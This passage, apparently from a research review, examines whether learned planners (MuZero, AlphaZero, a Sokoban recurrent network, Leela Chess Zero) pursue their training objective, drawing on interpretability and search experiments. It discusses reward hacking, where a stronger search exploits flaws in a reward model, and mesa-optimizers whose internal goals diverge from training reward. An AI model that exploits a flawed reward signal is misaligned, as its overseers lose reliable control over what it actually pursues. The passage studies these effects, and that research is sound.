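| 10 | 0.33 | 86% | 14% |
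| 50 | 0.17 | 81% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 74% | 26% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 11% | 89% |

B overtakes A in visits at about 400 simulations. With the 50 simulations that MuZero used in Atari, an agent that takes the most visited action would follow its policy and choose A. With the 800 that MuZero used in board games, the agent would choose B. If B's advantage in Q were 0.3 instead of 0.1, B would overtake A at about 40 simulations.

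The size of the advantage matters in tree search, unlike in best-of-n sampling. Tree search also eventually tries every action to which the policy gives some probability. Both differences give the objective more control than it has in the hospital program. But Q is different from the objective itself. In MuZero, Q is an average of predicted rewards and value estimates, all of which the network had to learn.

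### Does AlphaZero optimise reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that agents trained with reward don't generally end up pursuing reward. For systems that plan, Turner asks where most of the optimisation comes from. Turner agrees that a program optimises reward if it searches exhaustively, working backwards from every possible ending with an explicit reward. Turner doesn't say the same of AlphaZero as a whole, because its search relies on a value network, trained with reward, to judge positions that the search can't follow to the end. The combined system might therefore pursue something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger".

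A critic replied that AlphaZero does optimise reward, because its play approaches perfection as its search grows. If the program expanded the tree far enough, every branch would end in a finished game with a known result, and errors in the value network would no longer matter. On this view, the network only stores the results of earlier searches. If it overvalues captures, a deeper search will find the positions in which capturing loses. The critic also pointed out that programs of this kind give up pieces or territory when ahead to make the win safer, and take big risks when behind. An agent that pursued captured pieces or a large margin would not do this.

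The argument about perfect play is correct, but real searches are far too small to achieve it. A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves on average, which gives about 1.5 million ways to play the next four moves. The version of AlphaZero in the chess tournament described earlier ran 400 simulations per move. In the middle of a game, almost all of its judgements about who will win come from the value network.

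The sacrifices are good evidence that the system pursues winning rather than pieces, but they don't show whether the search or the network is responsible. A value network trained only on results would also learn to rate a safe small lead above a risky large one.

Turner's distinction is best treated as a matter of degree. Near the end of a game, AlphaZero's search can reach finished positions, where the simulator supplies the true result and the designated objective directly controls the choice of move. Earlier in the game, the objective affects the choice mostly through what the network learned from it. Turner allowed that the two sides might mean different things by "optimization target". Part of the dispute is indeed about whether a system counts as optimising reward if it would do so only with far more computation than it has.

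The critic's argument is weaker for MuZero, which has no simulator to correct its learned model. More simulations bring MuZero's search closer to the best plan according to that model, but that plan may be poor in the real game.

### Errors that a stronger search exploits

The hospital example shows how more search can make results worse. If the hospital wants cautious plans, the chance of getting one rises from 9.9% with one sample to a peak of 94.7% with 45 samples, because the classifier correctly rates cautious plans as safer than ordinary ones. With more samples, the chance falls because the program more often finds the rare plans that the classifier overrates.

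*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this rise and fall as common when language models use best-of-n sampling with an imperfect reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that the problem must appear once n is large enough. Both papers look for remedies that apply when the model runs. The first makes the selection more pessimistic without changing the reward model. The second studies a softer selection rule that lets developers choose a point between ordinary sampling and always taking the highest score.

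These remedies are designed to limit the score's control. That makes sense if the score is more reliable for familiar outputs than for strange ones, because staying close to the language model then keeps the system to outputs whose scores can be trusted. The experiments on MuZero tested whether a planner's learned model is also more reliable in familiar cases.

### How MuZero's model judges unfamiliar plans

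In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout, and saved copies of each agent at several stages of training.

One test of the accuracy of MuZero's model compared the total discounted reward that the model predicted for a sequence of actions from a given state with the total that the real environment gave. Since predicted reward is MuZero's designated objective, this measures how well the objective scores a plan. An error can come from the reward prediction or from the hidden states it depends on.

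The model was very accurate over one or two steps of the agent's own behaviour, but its errors grew over longer sequences, even those no longer than the sequences it was trained on. He et al. then tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four actions in the other two. Its error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take, in all three tasks and at every stage of training they examined.

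They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the agent's behaviour at other stages. Each model was most accurate about behaviour from its own stage. In the pole and landing tasks, early models made large errors about the better policies the agent learned later. A search can't reliably find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because He and colleagues compared only five steps there.

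The last experiment gave every action the same prior probability, so the policy no longer influenced the search. To isolate the model, it also replaced the value network's estimates with the results of random sequences of actions played out inside the model. In the pole task, this search had some success but did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. It failed completely in the landing task and Breakout.

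When the researchers restored the policy's guidance, search improved on the policy in the pole and landing tasks, though by much less than it did with a perfect model. In Breakout, search did no better than the policy alone. One likely reason guidance helps is that, in the pole task, it kept the search closer to actions the policy favoured, and the model predicted the results of those actions more accurately.

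Removing the policy prior therefore gave the search more freedom to choose plans whose predicted rewards were wrong, rather than putting the real objective in control. The policy restricts what MuZero's objective can select, but with a model this unreliable, the restriction also makes the objective more useful.

The last experiment makes MuZero look weaker than it is, because the complete system uses its value network. He and colleagues found that planning with the complete system substantially outperformed the policy throughout training in all three tasks. They tested only fully observable tasks without randomness. A MuZero variant with additional training targets might also learn a more accurate model.

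### Looking at the states MuZero imagines

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues asked how MuZero can play so well with an inaccurate model. They trained MuZero agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Each agent had a decoder, an extra network that learned to turn hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen. Adding the decoder did not consistently change how well the agents played.

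In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were clear a few moves ahead but had blurred by 20 moves ahead. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't show the ball even in the present frame. The hidden state may still have contained the ball's position, with the decoder failing to extract it, but MuZero's training does little to make the hidden state retain visual detail.

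The search tree in Gomoku contained impossible positions, including some reached by placing stones on occupied points or playing on after a win. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black already had, and the value estimate still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, value estimates stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end of the game. The pictures of these positions were blurry, but the information relevant to the objective remained.

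Guei and colleagues found that averaging also reduces the effect of errors. MuZero chooses actions using the mean of many value estimates, and in Go some estimates were too high and others too low. The mean over 15 or 30 successive imagined states was much more accurate than a single estimate. If a search makes n estimates of an action whose true value is μ, with errors δ₁ to δₙ, their average is

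μ + (δ₁ + … + δₙ)/n

so errors that are as often positive as negative tend to cancel. An error that always points the same way remains in full. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference, apparently because the estimates were consistently too high or too low, though the errors stayed within a limited range.

This helps resolve the dispute about AlphaZero and its critic's claim that search removes errors. More simulations can remove random errors, but they can remove a shared bias only if the search also reaches states where it can check the true result.

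The playing results fit this account. Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations per move and compared each agent with its own performance at 400 simulations. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already scored close to the maximum. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The researchers suggest that accumulated errors in the model caused the drop, but they didn't test this directly. Their agents were small and had trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, so a larger MuZero might tolerate much longer searches.

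### Removing search from training and from acting

Hamrick and colleagues compared MuZero with and without search and showed that most of the benefit of search ends up in the policy. They also measured separately the two ways in which search helps during training. Using a full search only to compute the policy's targets raised performance from 46.7% to 68.5% of full MuZero's, using it only to choose moves raised it to 66.7%, and using it for both raised it to 90.3%.

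So the designated objective had most of its effect during training, through the policy that the search trained. If someone changed the predicted rewards after training, even an agent that searched would change its behavior only to the extent that the search could override the policy and the old value estimates.

A shallow search was enough to have this effect. During training, trees only two steps deep produced a reasonably good policy, even in Sokoban and Go. A shallow search gets most of its information from the value function, so these agents improved mainly by comparing learned estimates of nearby states and seldom followed predicted rewards far into the future.

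Hamrick and colleagues also tested trained agents with much more search than they had in training. Across the tasks in this test, which left out Go, agents that acted without any search scored 7.4 percentage points below full MuZero. But raising the number of simulations to 625, from 50 or fewer in training, reduced the median score by 4.7 points relative to normal MuZero, possibly because errors built up in the model. Results varied by task, with slight gains in Sokoban and in Acrobot, the pendulum task.

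Even when the real simulator replaced the learned model, extra search raised the median score by only about two points. In the simplified Pac-Man game with unfamiliar mazes, scores began to fall beyond 125 simulations with the learned model. With the simulator, they held up for longer but had begun to fall by 3,125 simulations. Since the simulator's predictions are exact, the remaining errors must have come from the value function and the policy.

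These results show that more search does not always give the objective more control. It gives more weight to the planner's scores, as Grill and colleagues showed, but whether that brings the agent closer to real reward depends on how accurate those scores are for the states the longer search reaches.

### Predicting an agent from its plans

Even if the designated objective only partly controls what the agent does, the plan its search produces could still reveal what it is about to do. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested this in Sokoban with four agents. MuZero and Thinker plan with a world model. DRC is the recurrent network that plays well without a world model, and IMPALA is a standard network that tends to do poorly at tasks requiring planning.

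The researchers trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. As a baseline, the network saw only the current state and the action the agent was taking. The researchers then added information from inside the agent: the most visited line of play in the search tree for MuZero, all the imagined sequences for Thinker, and hidden-layer activations for DRC and IMPALA.

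With 50,000 training examples, access to MuZero's plan raised the accuracy from 40% to 87%. If mistakes on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans gave a similar gain, while hidden activations from DRC and IMPALA gave only a moderate one.

MuZero searches again after every move, so it could abandon its earlier plan. That the plan still predicts its actions this well shows that the agent usually keeps to the line of play it has found. The result doesn't show how much the predicted reward contributed to that line, since the policy, the world model and the value function also shaped it. A planner that simply followed its policy's initial output would be just as easy to predict from its plan.

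The smaller gain for DRC is also hard to interpret. Its activations may contain a plan in a form that is hard to read, or they may only represent the current position more conveniently than the raw picture does. IMPALA, which nobody had reason to think was planning, gained too, so an improvement in prediction alone does not show that a network has a plan.

Chung and colleagues also marked a random empty square in blue, which had no effect on the game or the reward, and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The plans of MuZero and Thinker helped with this prediction, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't. The researchers suggest that DRC and IMPALA ignored the colour because it was irrelevant to reward. The original MuZero might have ignored it too, but for this experiment the researchers had trained its world model to reproduce the whole picture.

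An agent can be predictable without explicit plans. For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers trained a world model that the agents themselves never used, ran each agent inside it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the world model was nearly perfect.

They then made accurate modelling harder by shrinking the world model, by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, and by showing the agent's position incorrectly. Action predictions based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulating the other two agents. A simulated agent that meets a badly predicted state may do something it would never do in the real game. But MuZero acts on its plan even when the plan is wrong about what will happen, so the plan still predicts its next actions well.

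## What a network trained on Sokoban learned without a planner

The puzzle game Sokoban offers a direct test of whether training alone can produce a planner. Researchers trained a network with no world model, search procedure or reward predictor to play it, then examined its activations and weights to see how it chooses moves. They found a plan in the network's memory and much of the mechanism that builds it, but it is less clear that they found an objective.

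### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playable area. The agent receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. The training set contains 900,000 layouts, which are too varied to solve with a memorised list of moves.

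In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version that later researchers studied most has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's memory has the same shape as the board, with 32 numbers for each square. To update a square, a layer mainly uses the numbers in the three-by-three block around it, so information usually spreads by one square per update. The memory carries over from one move to the next. The network has about 1.3 million weights.

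After its ninth update, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of the return it will receive. Training uses v as a baseline for judging moves. Roughly, it changes the weights in proportion to

(G − v) ∇ log π(a)

where G is the return that followed, π(a) is the probability the network gave to the move it made, and ∇ is the direction of change that raises that probability fastest. If v was 9 and the return was 11, training makes the move more likely. If the return was 7, training makes it less likely.

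The DRC has a dedicated output, v, for predicting return, but no planner uses it. The agent doesn't use v when it plays, so deleting that output after training would leave every move unchanged.

### Behaviour that looked like planning

Guez and colleagues looked for planning in the agent's behaviour. They reasoned that a planner should handle unfamiliar puzzles, learn from fairly little data and perform better with more time to compute.

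The DRC did all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of test levels, compared with 56% for a value iteration network, which has a planning procedure built in. A DRC trained on only 10,000 levels did almost as well on new levels as on those it had seen, with a gap of 6.5 percentage points. Holding trained agents still at the start of each level gave the network up to ten extra steps of computation, and the agents then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

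These results are compatible with planning, but a large enough collection of good heuristics might also produce them. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out which it used.

### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They guessed that a network with a board-shaped memory would store its plan square by square, so they looked for two concepts at each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it. Either concept takes the value "never" if no such move will happen.

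To look for these concepts, Bush and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations. Each probe received only the 32 numbers, g, that one layer stores for one square. For each possible answer k, it calculated the score

ℓₖ = wₖ · g

and chose the answer with the highest score. With five possible answers, a probe has 160 weights, too few to solve a Sokoban level by itself.

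The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and produces few false positives. In the middle layer, the scores for the four box directions were between 0.91 and 0.93, and those for the player's directions were 0.82 or 0.83. Probes given only what the board showed on the square scored 0 for three of the box directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

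Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained much larger probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the move one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only somewhat better than probes that read the raw board. The plan is therefore more like a map with arrows than a list.

The map improves as the network computes. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the arrows matched its later behaviour more and more closely. In individual levels, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes the network drew a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was blocked. Bush and colleagues took this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, although their evidence for this consists of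 examples.

To test whether the arrows control behaviour, they intervened on the activations by adding a probe's weights to the memory of a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

Adding the vector wₖ to the network's activations raises the probe's score for answer k by the squared length of wₖ. The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added the "never" vector along the short route and a vector for the direction of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar length.

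| Layer | Player's route, trained probes | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did better than random vectors in every layer. The evidence is weakest for the box's route in layer 1, where the gap is smallest. Random vectors also redirected the player about 30% of the time on average, and the results varied widely between vectors, so a single successful edit would be weak evidence.

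The plan appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies with a clear plan in memory were also the ones that benefited from extra computation time.

Du and Chung (2026) partly checked these findings in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*. They gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, while withholding the original results and internet access. Du and Chung had divided the original findings into 11 parts, and the teams recovered an average of 8.33 over three runs. The teams did best at finding the concepts with probes, had more trouble with interventions, and missed the finding that the network plans from both ends. Chung helped to write both papers, and the experiment measured agreement with the first, so it is not a fully independent replication.

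### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues, at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, trained their own DRC for two billion steps and studied its plans on much harder levels. Their box-direction probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

Each intervention made the smallest change to the activations that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level. Changing a box's arrow redirected the box as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many attempts failed because the new direction would have got the box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and required only one to work without causing an obvious deadlock. For the player's arrows, the corresponding rates were 7.1% and 20.7%, so on hard levels the plan for the boxes had much more control over the network's behavior than the plan for the player. When the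 researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its total reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push can do the most damage. The agent's plan was less accurate than usual when a circle began, and it improved faster during the circle than at other times.

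Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent was circling to gain computing time. When they made it stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced individual circles with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps, the median solution length in the training set. When they retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it learned to stand still instead of making many of its circles. Training had therefore taught the agent to give up a little reward for more computation before it acted.

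The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search, which they define as generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each and picking the one with the highest value. They found no sign of a separate value for each plan. The network might instead improve a single plan by applying heuristics repeatedly.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and traced how its weights build the plan. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels.

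They classified 59 as *path channels*, which store the plan. A path channel for "box right", for example, is active on the squares from which a box will later move right. Twenty path channels track boxes, ten track the player and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark the targets, eight select the next move and 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels represent roughly the next ten moves, while others represent moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan two pushes across the same square. If it plans to push one box right across a square and later push another down across it, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is complete.

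To test the classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To control for group size, they also erased 37 random path channels, which reduced the rate by 41.3%. Long-term planning thus depends mainly on the path channels, though the others also contribute.

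They then edited channels directly to make the agent take a different action.

| Edited activations | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Earlier player-direction probe | 20.7% |

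The two highest scores are the least informative about planning because they come from channels just before the output, where an edit almost determines the move. The path channels' scores are better evidence that the plan controls behaviour. The player channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

Because individual channels store the plan, the researchers could trace how the network builds it through the weights that connect those channels. First, the weights that take the board as input activate path channels beside the boxes, the player and the targets. Other weights, called *plan extension kernels*, copy an active "box right" value to the next square on the route. One set extends routes forward from the boxes, and another extends them backward from the targets. The weights that let a route turn are weaker, so it tends to continue straight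 until something blocks it. Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop the extension.

The same mechanism also removes bad routes. When a route runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the route, square by square, and weakens the choice that led to the dead end, so an alternative can replace it. The researchers tested this by making the negative values positive. The adjacent part of the route then did not fade in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

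If two routes from a box remain, they compete because short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square. A slightly stronger direction soon eliminates the others. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

The account was accurate enough to fix a failure on boards much larger than those used in training, where the network's routes faded before they connected. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 kept the routes active for longer. The network could then solve a winding type of level at sizes up to 25 by 25, where before it had failed at 16 by 16.

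The competition between directions emerged after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained and examined four more networks from different random starting points. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and plan extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. The original network is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, although all five had the same architecture and learned the same game.

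The researchers still don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the player one square sometimes changes its plan.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

FAR.AI's researchers called the DRC a "mesa-optimizer" in their 2024 post *Pacing Outside the Box*, but cautioned that "it's not clear that it will behave as a utility maximizer". The later *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents the network as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and identifies both an internal planning process and a learned value function.

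The proposed value function consists of the path-channel activations. Targets send positive values along a route and obstacles send negative ones, and where routes conflict, the network follows the one with the stronger activation. This resembles a function that assigns a value to each action on each square. But the training reward in FAR.AI's version of the game subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a value function that followed it would give longer routes lower values, which the path channels do not do.

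The network still usually takes the shorter route, because shorter routes tend to connect first. Suppose two routes join a box to a target, one six squares long and the other ten, and each update extends a route by one square from both ends. The short route is complete after three updates and the long one after five. By then, the short route has begun to suppress the long one.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the longer route a head start. They set up the network's memory with one route of length 13 and another of length 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. Six extra pushes reduce the reward by at least 0.6, so a planner that accounted for this would have chosen the shorter route both times. In ordinary levels, the first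 route to connect is usually the shortest, so training put little pressure on the network to correct the difference. This is the same kind of mismatch as in Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example, though it does little harm here.

The step cost does appear in the output v, which has no effect on play, but not in the activations that determine the route. A probe that read a whole layer accounted for at least 97.7% of the variation in v. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network estimates v largely by counting the squares on its planned route, since the number of remaining steps almost determines the remaining reward. If so, the DRC forms a plan and then calculates v from it, whereas MuZero uses value estimates to choose a plan.

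Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires both a search and an explicit internal objective. The evidence that the DRC searches is now fairly good. The later study found routes that exist side by side, compete and fail at obstacles. FAR.AI's researchers had not found this when they doubted that the DRC searches. The DRC compares pieces of routes rather than complete plans, but the FAR.AI researchers' definition of search allows that.

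The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. A path channel's activation is both part of the plan and the measure of that part's strength, so the network has no separate score for a finished plan. The measure is also local. In one level, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target, a plan that a search would reject if it scored whole plans by how many boxes ended up on targets. The DRC does evaluate routes, but its evaluation is closer to checking whether a route connects than to estimating how much reward a plan will earn.

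Whether that makes the DRC a mesa-optimizer depends on how broadly "objective" is defined. FAR.AI's work on Sokoban grew out of a study of a simpler network that can connect any two points in a maze. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* calls that network technically a learned optimizer, while cautioning that the range of goals it can optimise is very limited. The DRC solves a much harder problem, but it also pursues only one kind of goal.

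### Where the goal is

The DRC's goal has two parts, and the network handles them differently. One part, the location of the targets, changes from level to level, so the network reads it from the board. If an experimenter moves a target, the backward routes start from the new square. In this respect, the DRC resembles a goal-conditioned policy.

The rule that boxes belong on targets never changes, and nobody has found a single place where the network stores it. It is implicit in the weights that start routes at boxes and targets, those that stop routes when they arrive, and those that turn a box's route into moves for the player. To make the network push boxes off targets or gather them along a wall, an experimenter would probably have to change many of these weights consistently.

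The eight channels that mainly mark targets are not a goal component, because editing them would still leave the network pushing boxes onto targets. The edit might make the network treat an ordinary square as a target, much as painting a target on the board would. Even that could fail, because the edit would compete with the real board, which feeds into every layer on every pass.

The edits in these Sokoban studies changed the agent's moves and routes but not its goal, although researchers have tried to change the goals of other trained networks. The studies show that a plan can be separate enough to edit, but they don't show the same for the goal. The network learned some kind of evaluation, but the studies did not demonstrate a component that could hold a different goal.

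This fits Beren Millidge's argument that training a network on one goal creates no pressure to keep that goal replaceable. The 900,000 levels had different walls, boxes and targets, and the network learned a general method for handling them, but what counted as success was the same in every level. Sokoban is therefore a poor test of whether varied goals would produce a goal component, though it is a good test of whether varied problems produce planning.

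### How much the design helped

Guez and colleagues described the DRC as having only "weak but common inductive biases", meaning that its design favours some solutions without specifying a planning procedure. The design still suits Sokoban very well, because each square of the board has its own place in memory and each update connects neighbouring squares, just as each push moves a box to a neighbouring square. The plan extension kernels rely directly on this match between the network and the game.

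The network's performance depended on its grid-shaped memory as well as on recurrence. When Guez and colleagues replaced that memory with a flat list of numbers, the network solved 74% of levels instead of 99%. A smaller network with a flat memory also gained nothing from extra thinking time.

Repeated passes mattered less than additional layers. Bush and colleagues examined a DRC with nine layers and one pass per move, and another with one layer and nine passes. Both networks stored plans that improved with time, and interventions worked on both. After 100 million steps, the nine-layer network solved 94.2% of new levels and the one-layer network solved 84.9%. With extra thinking time, the nine-layer network solved 5.3% more medium levels, while the one-layer network solved only 0.8% more.

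A plan can form even without recurrence. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet, which passes each board through a fixed stack of layers, here grouped into 24 blocks, and keeps no memory between moves. The probes' accuracy rose until about the tenth block for the boxes' movements and until about the sixteenth for the player's, which suggests that the network planned the boxes' movements before the player's route. Interventions on the first block were very successful.

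Taufeeque and colleagues found something similar in a ResNet with nine blocks, whose box plan was about as easy to read as the DRC's. The ResNet computed its plan again for each move and couldn't improve it by waiting. After two billion steps, it solved 59.4% of medium levels against the DRC's 76.6%, although it had more than twice as many weights. This fits the argument that planning takes more weights in a network without loops. But like the DRC, the ResNets process the board as a grid, so these results don't show what a network without that advantage would learn.

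Less is known about the effect of the value output. Training v to match the return also adjusts the layers that v shares with the policy, which could lead those layers to represent the future. All the Sokoban networks that these researchers examined had a value output, so comparing them can't show whether a plan would have formed without one. Reward also shaped the policy directly, and a DRC trained only to imitate good moves might have learned something different.

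The evidence from a second game is much weaker. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They found little sign that the network represents the direction from which the player will next enter each square, as it had in Sokoban. Probes did better when predicting only the next 16 steps. They could tell from a single square whether the player would visit it, but needed the surrounding squares to predict the direction well. Bush and colleagues could not tell whether the network stores only which squares the player will visit, or also stores directions in a more spread-out form. They call these results very preliminary and leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general environment.

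## What a chess network learned from the output of a search

Unlike the Sokoban networks, which learned to plan from reward alone, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero learned from a planner. It has a policy output, a value output and an external tree search, so researchers can compare the move the network would play on its own, the move its evaluations rank highest and the move the search finds.

### A policy trained to predict a search

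Most research on Leela's internals concerns one network, T82. It is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights, and it holds a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares. After the last layer, the policy output gives each legal move a probability, using only the numbers for the move's starting and ending squares. The value output gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

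When Leela plays as a full engine, it runs a tree search much like MuZero's on top of the network and plays the most visited move. The search values each new position at the win probability minus the loss probability. Unlike MuZero's search, Leela's assigns checkmates and draws their exact values when it reaches them.

The same search produces the training data. The engine plays games against itself, and the policy learns, like MuZero's, to predict how the search divided its visits among the moves. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the general formula for AlphaZero's target:

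π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

where N(a) is the number of visits to move a, and the sum runs over all moves b. With τ at 1, as in Leela's policy target, π(a) is simply the share of visits. Training adjusts the network's probabilities p to reduce the cross-entropy, −Σ π(a) log p(a). If a search gives three moves 600, 150 and 50 visits, the target is 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%. A network that predicts 50%, 30% and 20% has a loss of 0.85 nats, while a perfect prediction would have a loss of 0.70. The value output learns separately to predict the result of the game.

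T82's developers trained it on searches that used an earlier network, so T82 did not produce its own training games (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*).

Leela's T82 network was trained to agree with an explicit planner about which moves were good, so any look-ahead inside it is weaker evidence than the Sokoban results that networks learn to plan without a planner to imitate. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a network trained to predict the results of planning might develop planning machinery, and T82 fits that case. Look-ahead in T82 can't show that a network trained only on wins and losses would develop it too.

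However, the training target contains the search's result for the current move but none of the lines of play behind it. The network could have matched that result by recognising patterns on the board, so any representation of later moves would still be something it learned without being explicitly trained to.

### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues looked for such representations in chess puzzles with one winning move. They kept about 22,500 puzzles that T82 solved and a smaller network did not. In a typical example, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, then checkmates with a rook. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

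They first used activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected T82's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They ran T82 on both boards and copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If the probability of the winning move fell, the original activations for that square carried information the network needed.

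Patching the landing square of the third move in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the largest effect from any square averaged only 0.55.

The researchers then found an attention head that carries this information back to the landing square of the first move. The head has 4,096 connections, one for each pair of squares. Setting the single connection between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together.

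Other heads follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the square where the third move lands, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. This suggests the network works out some consequences of having the piece on that square.

A probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. These results apply to difficult puzzles that the network solves. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. They studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares lines.

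### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025) took up both questions in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Probes extracted some information about the seventh move, the player's fourth, but their accuracy fell with distance and was low by then. Patching showed that the landing square of the fifth move affected the first move in most of the puzzle groups tested.

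The look-ahead depends heavily on the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. The head responds to this pattern whether the pattern begins at the first move or later in the line. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head is more active in lines that don't.

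To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is what one would expect if the network weighs the lines against each other, but it doesn't show that each line has its own value.

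*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines BT4, a newer Leela network, and identifies the 100 internal features that most affect each of its top two moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7%, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set. The network therefore seems to process candidate moves in parallel, mostly using different features for each.

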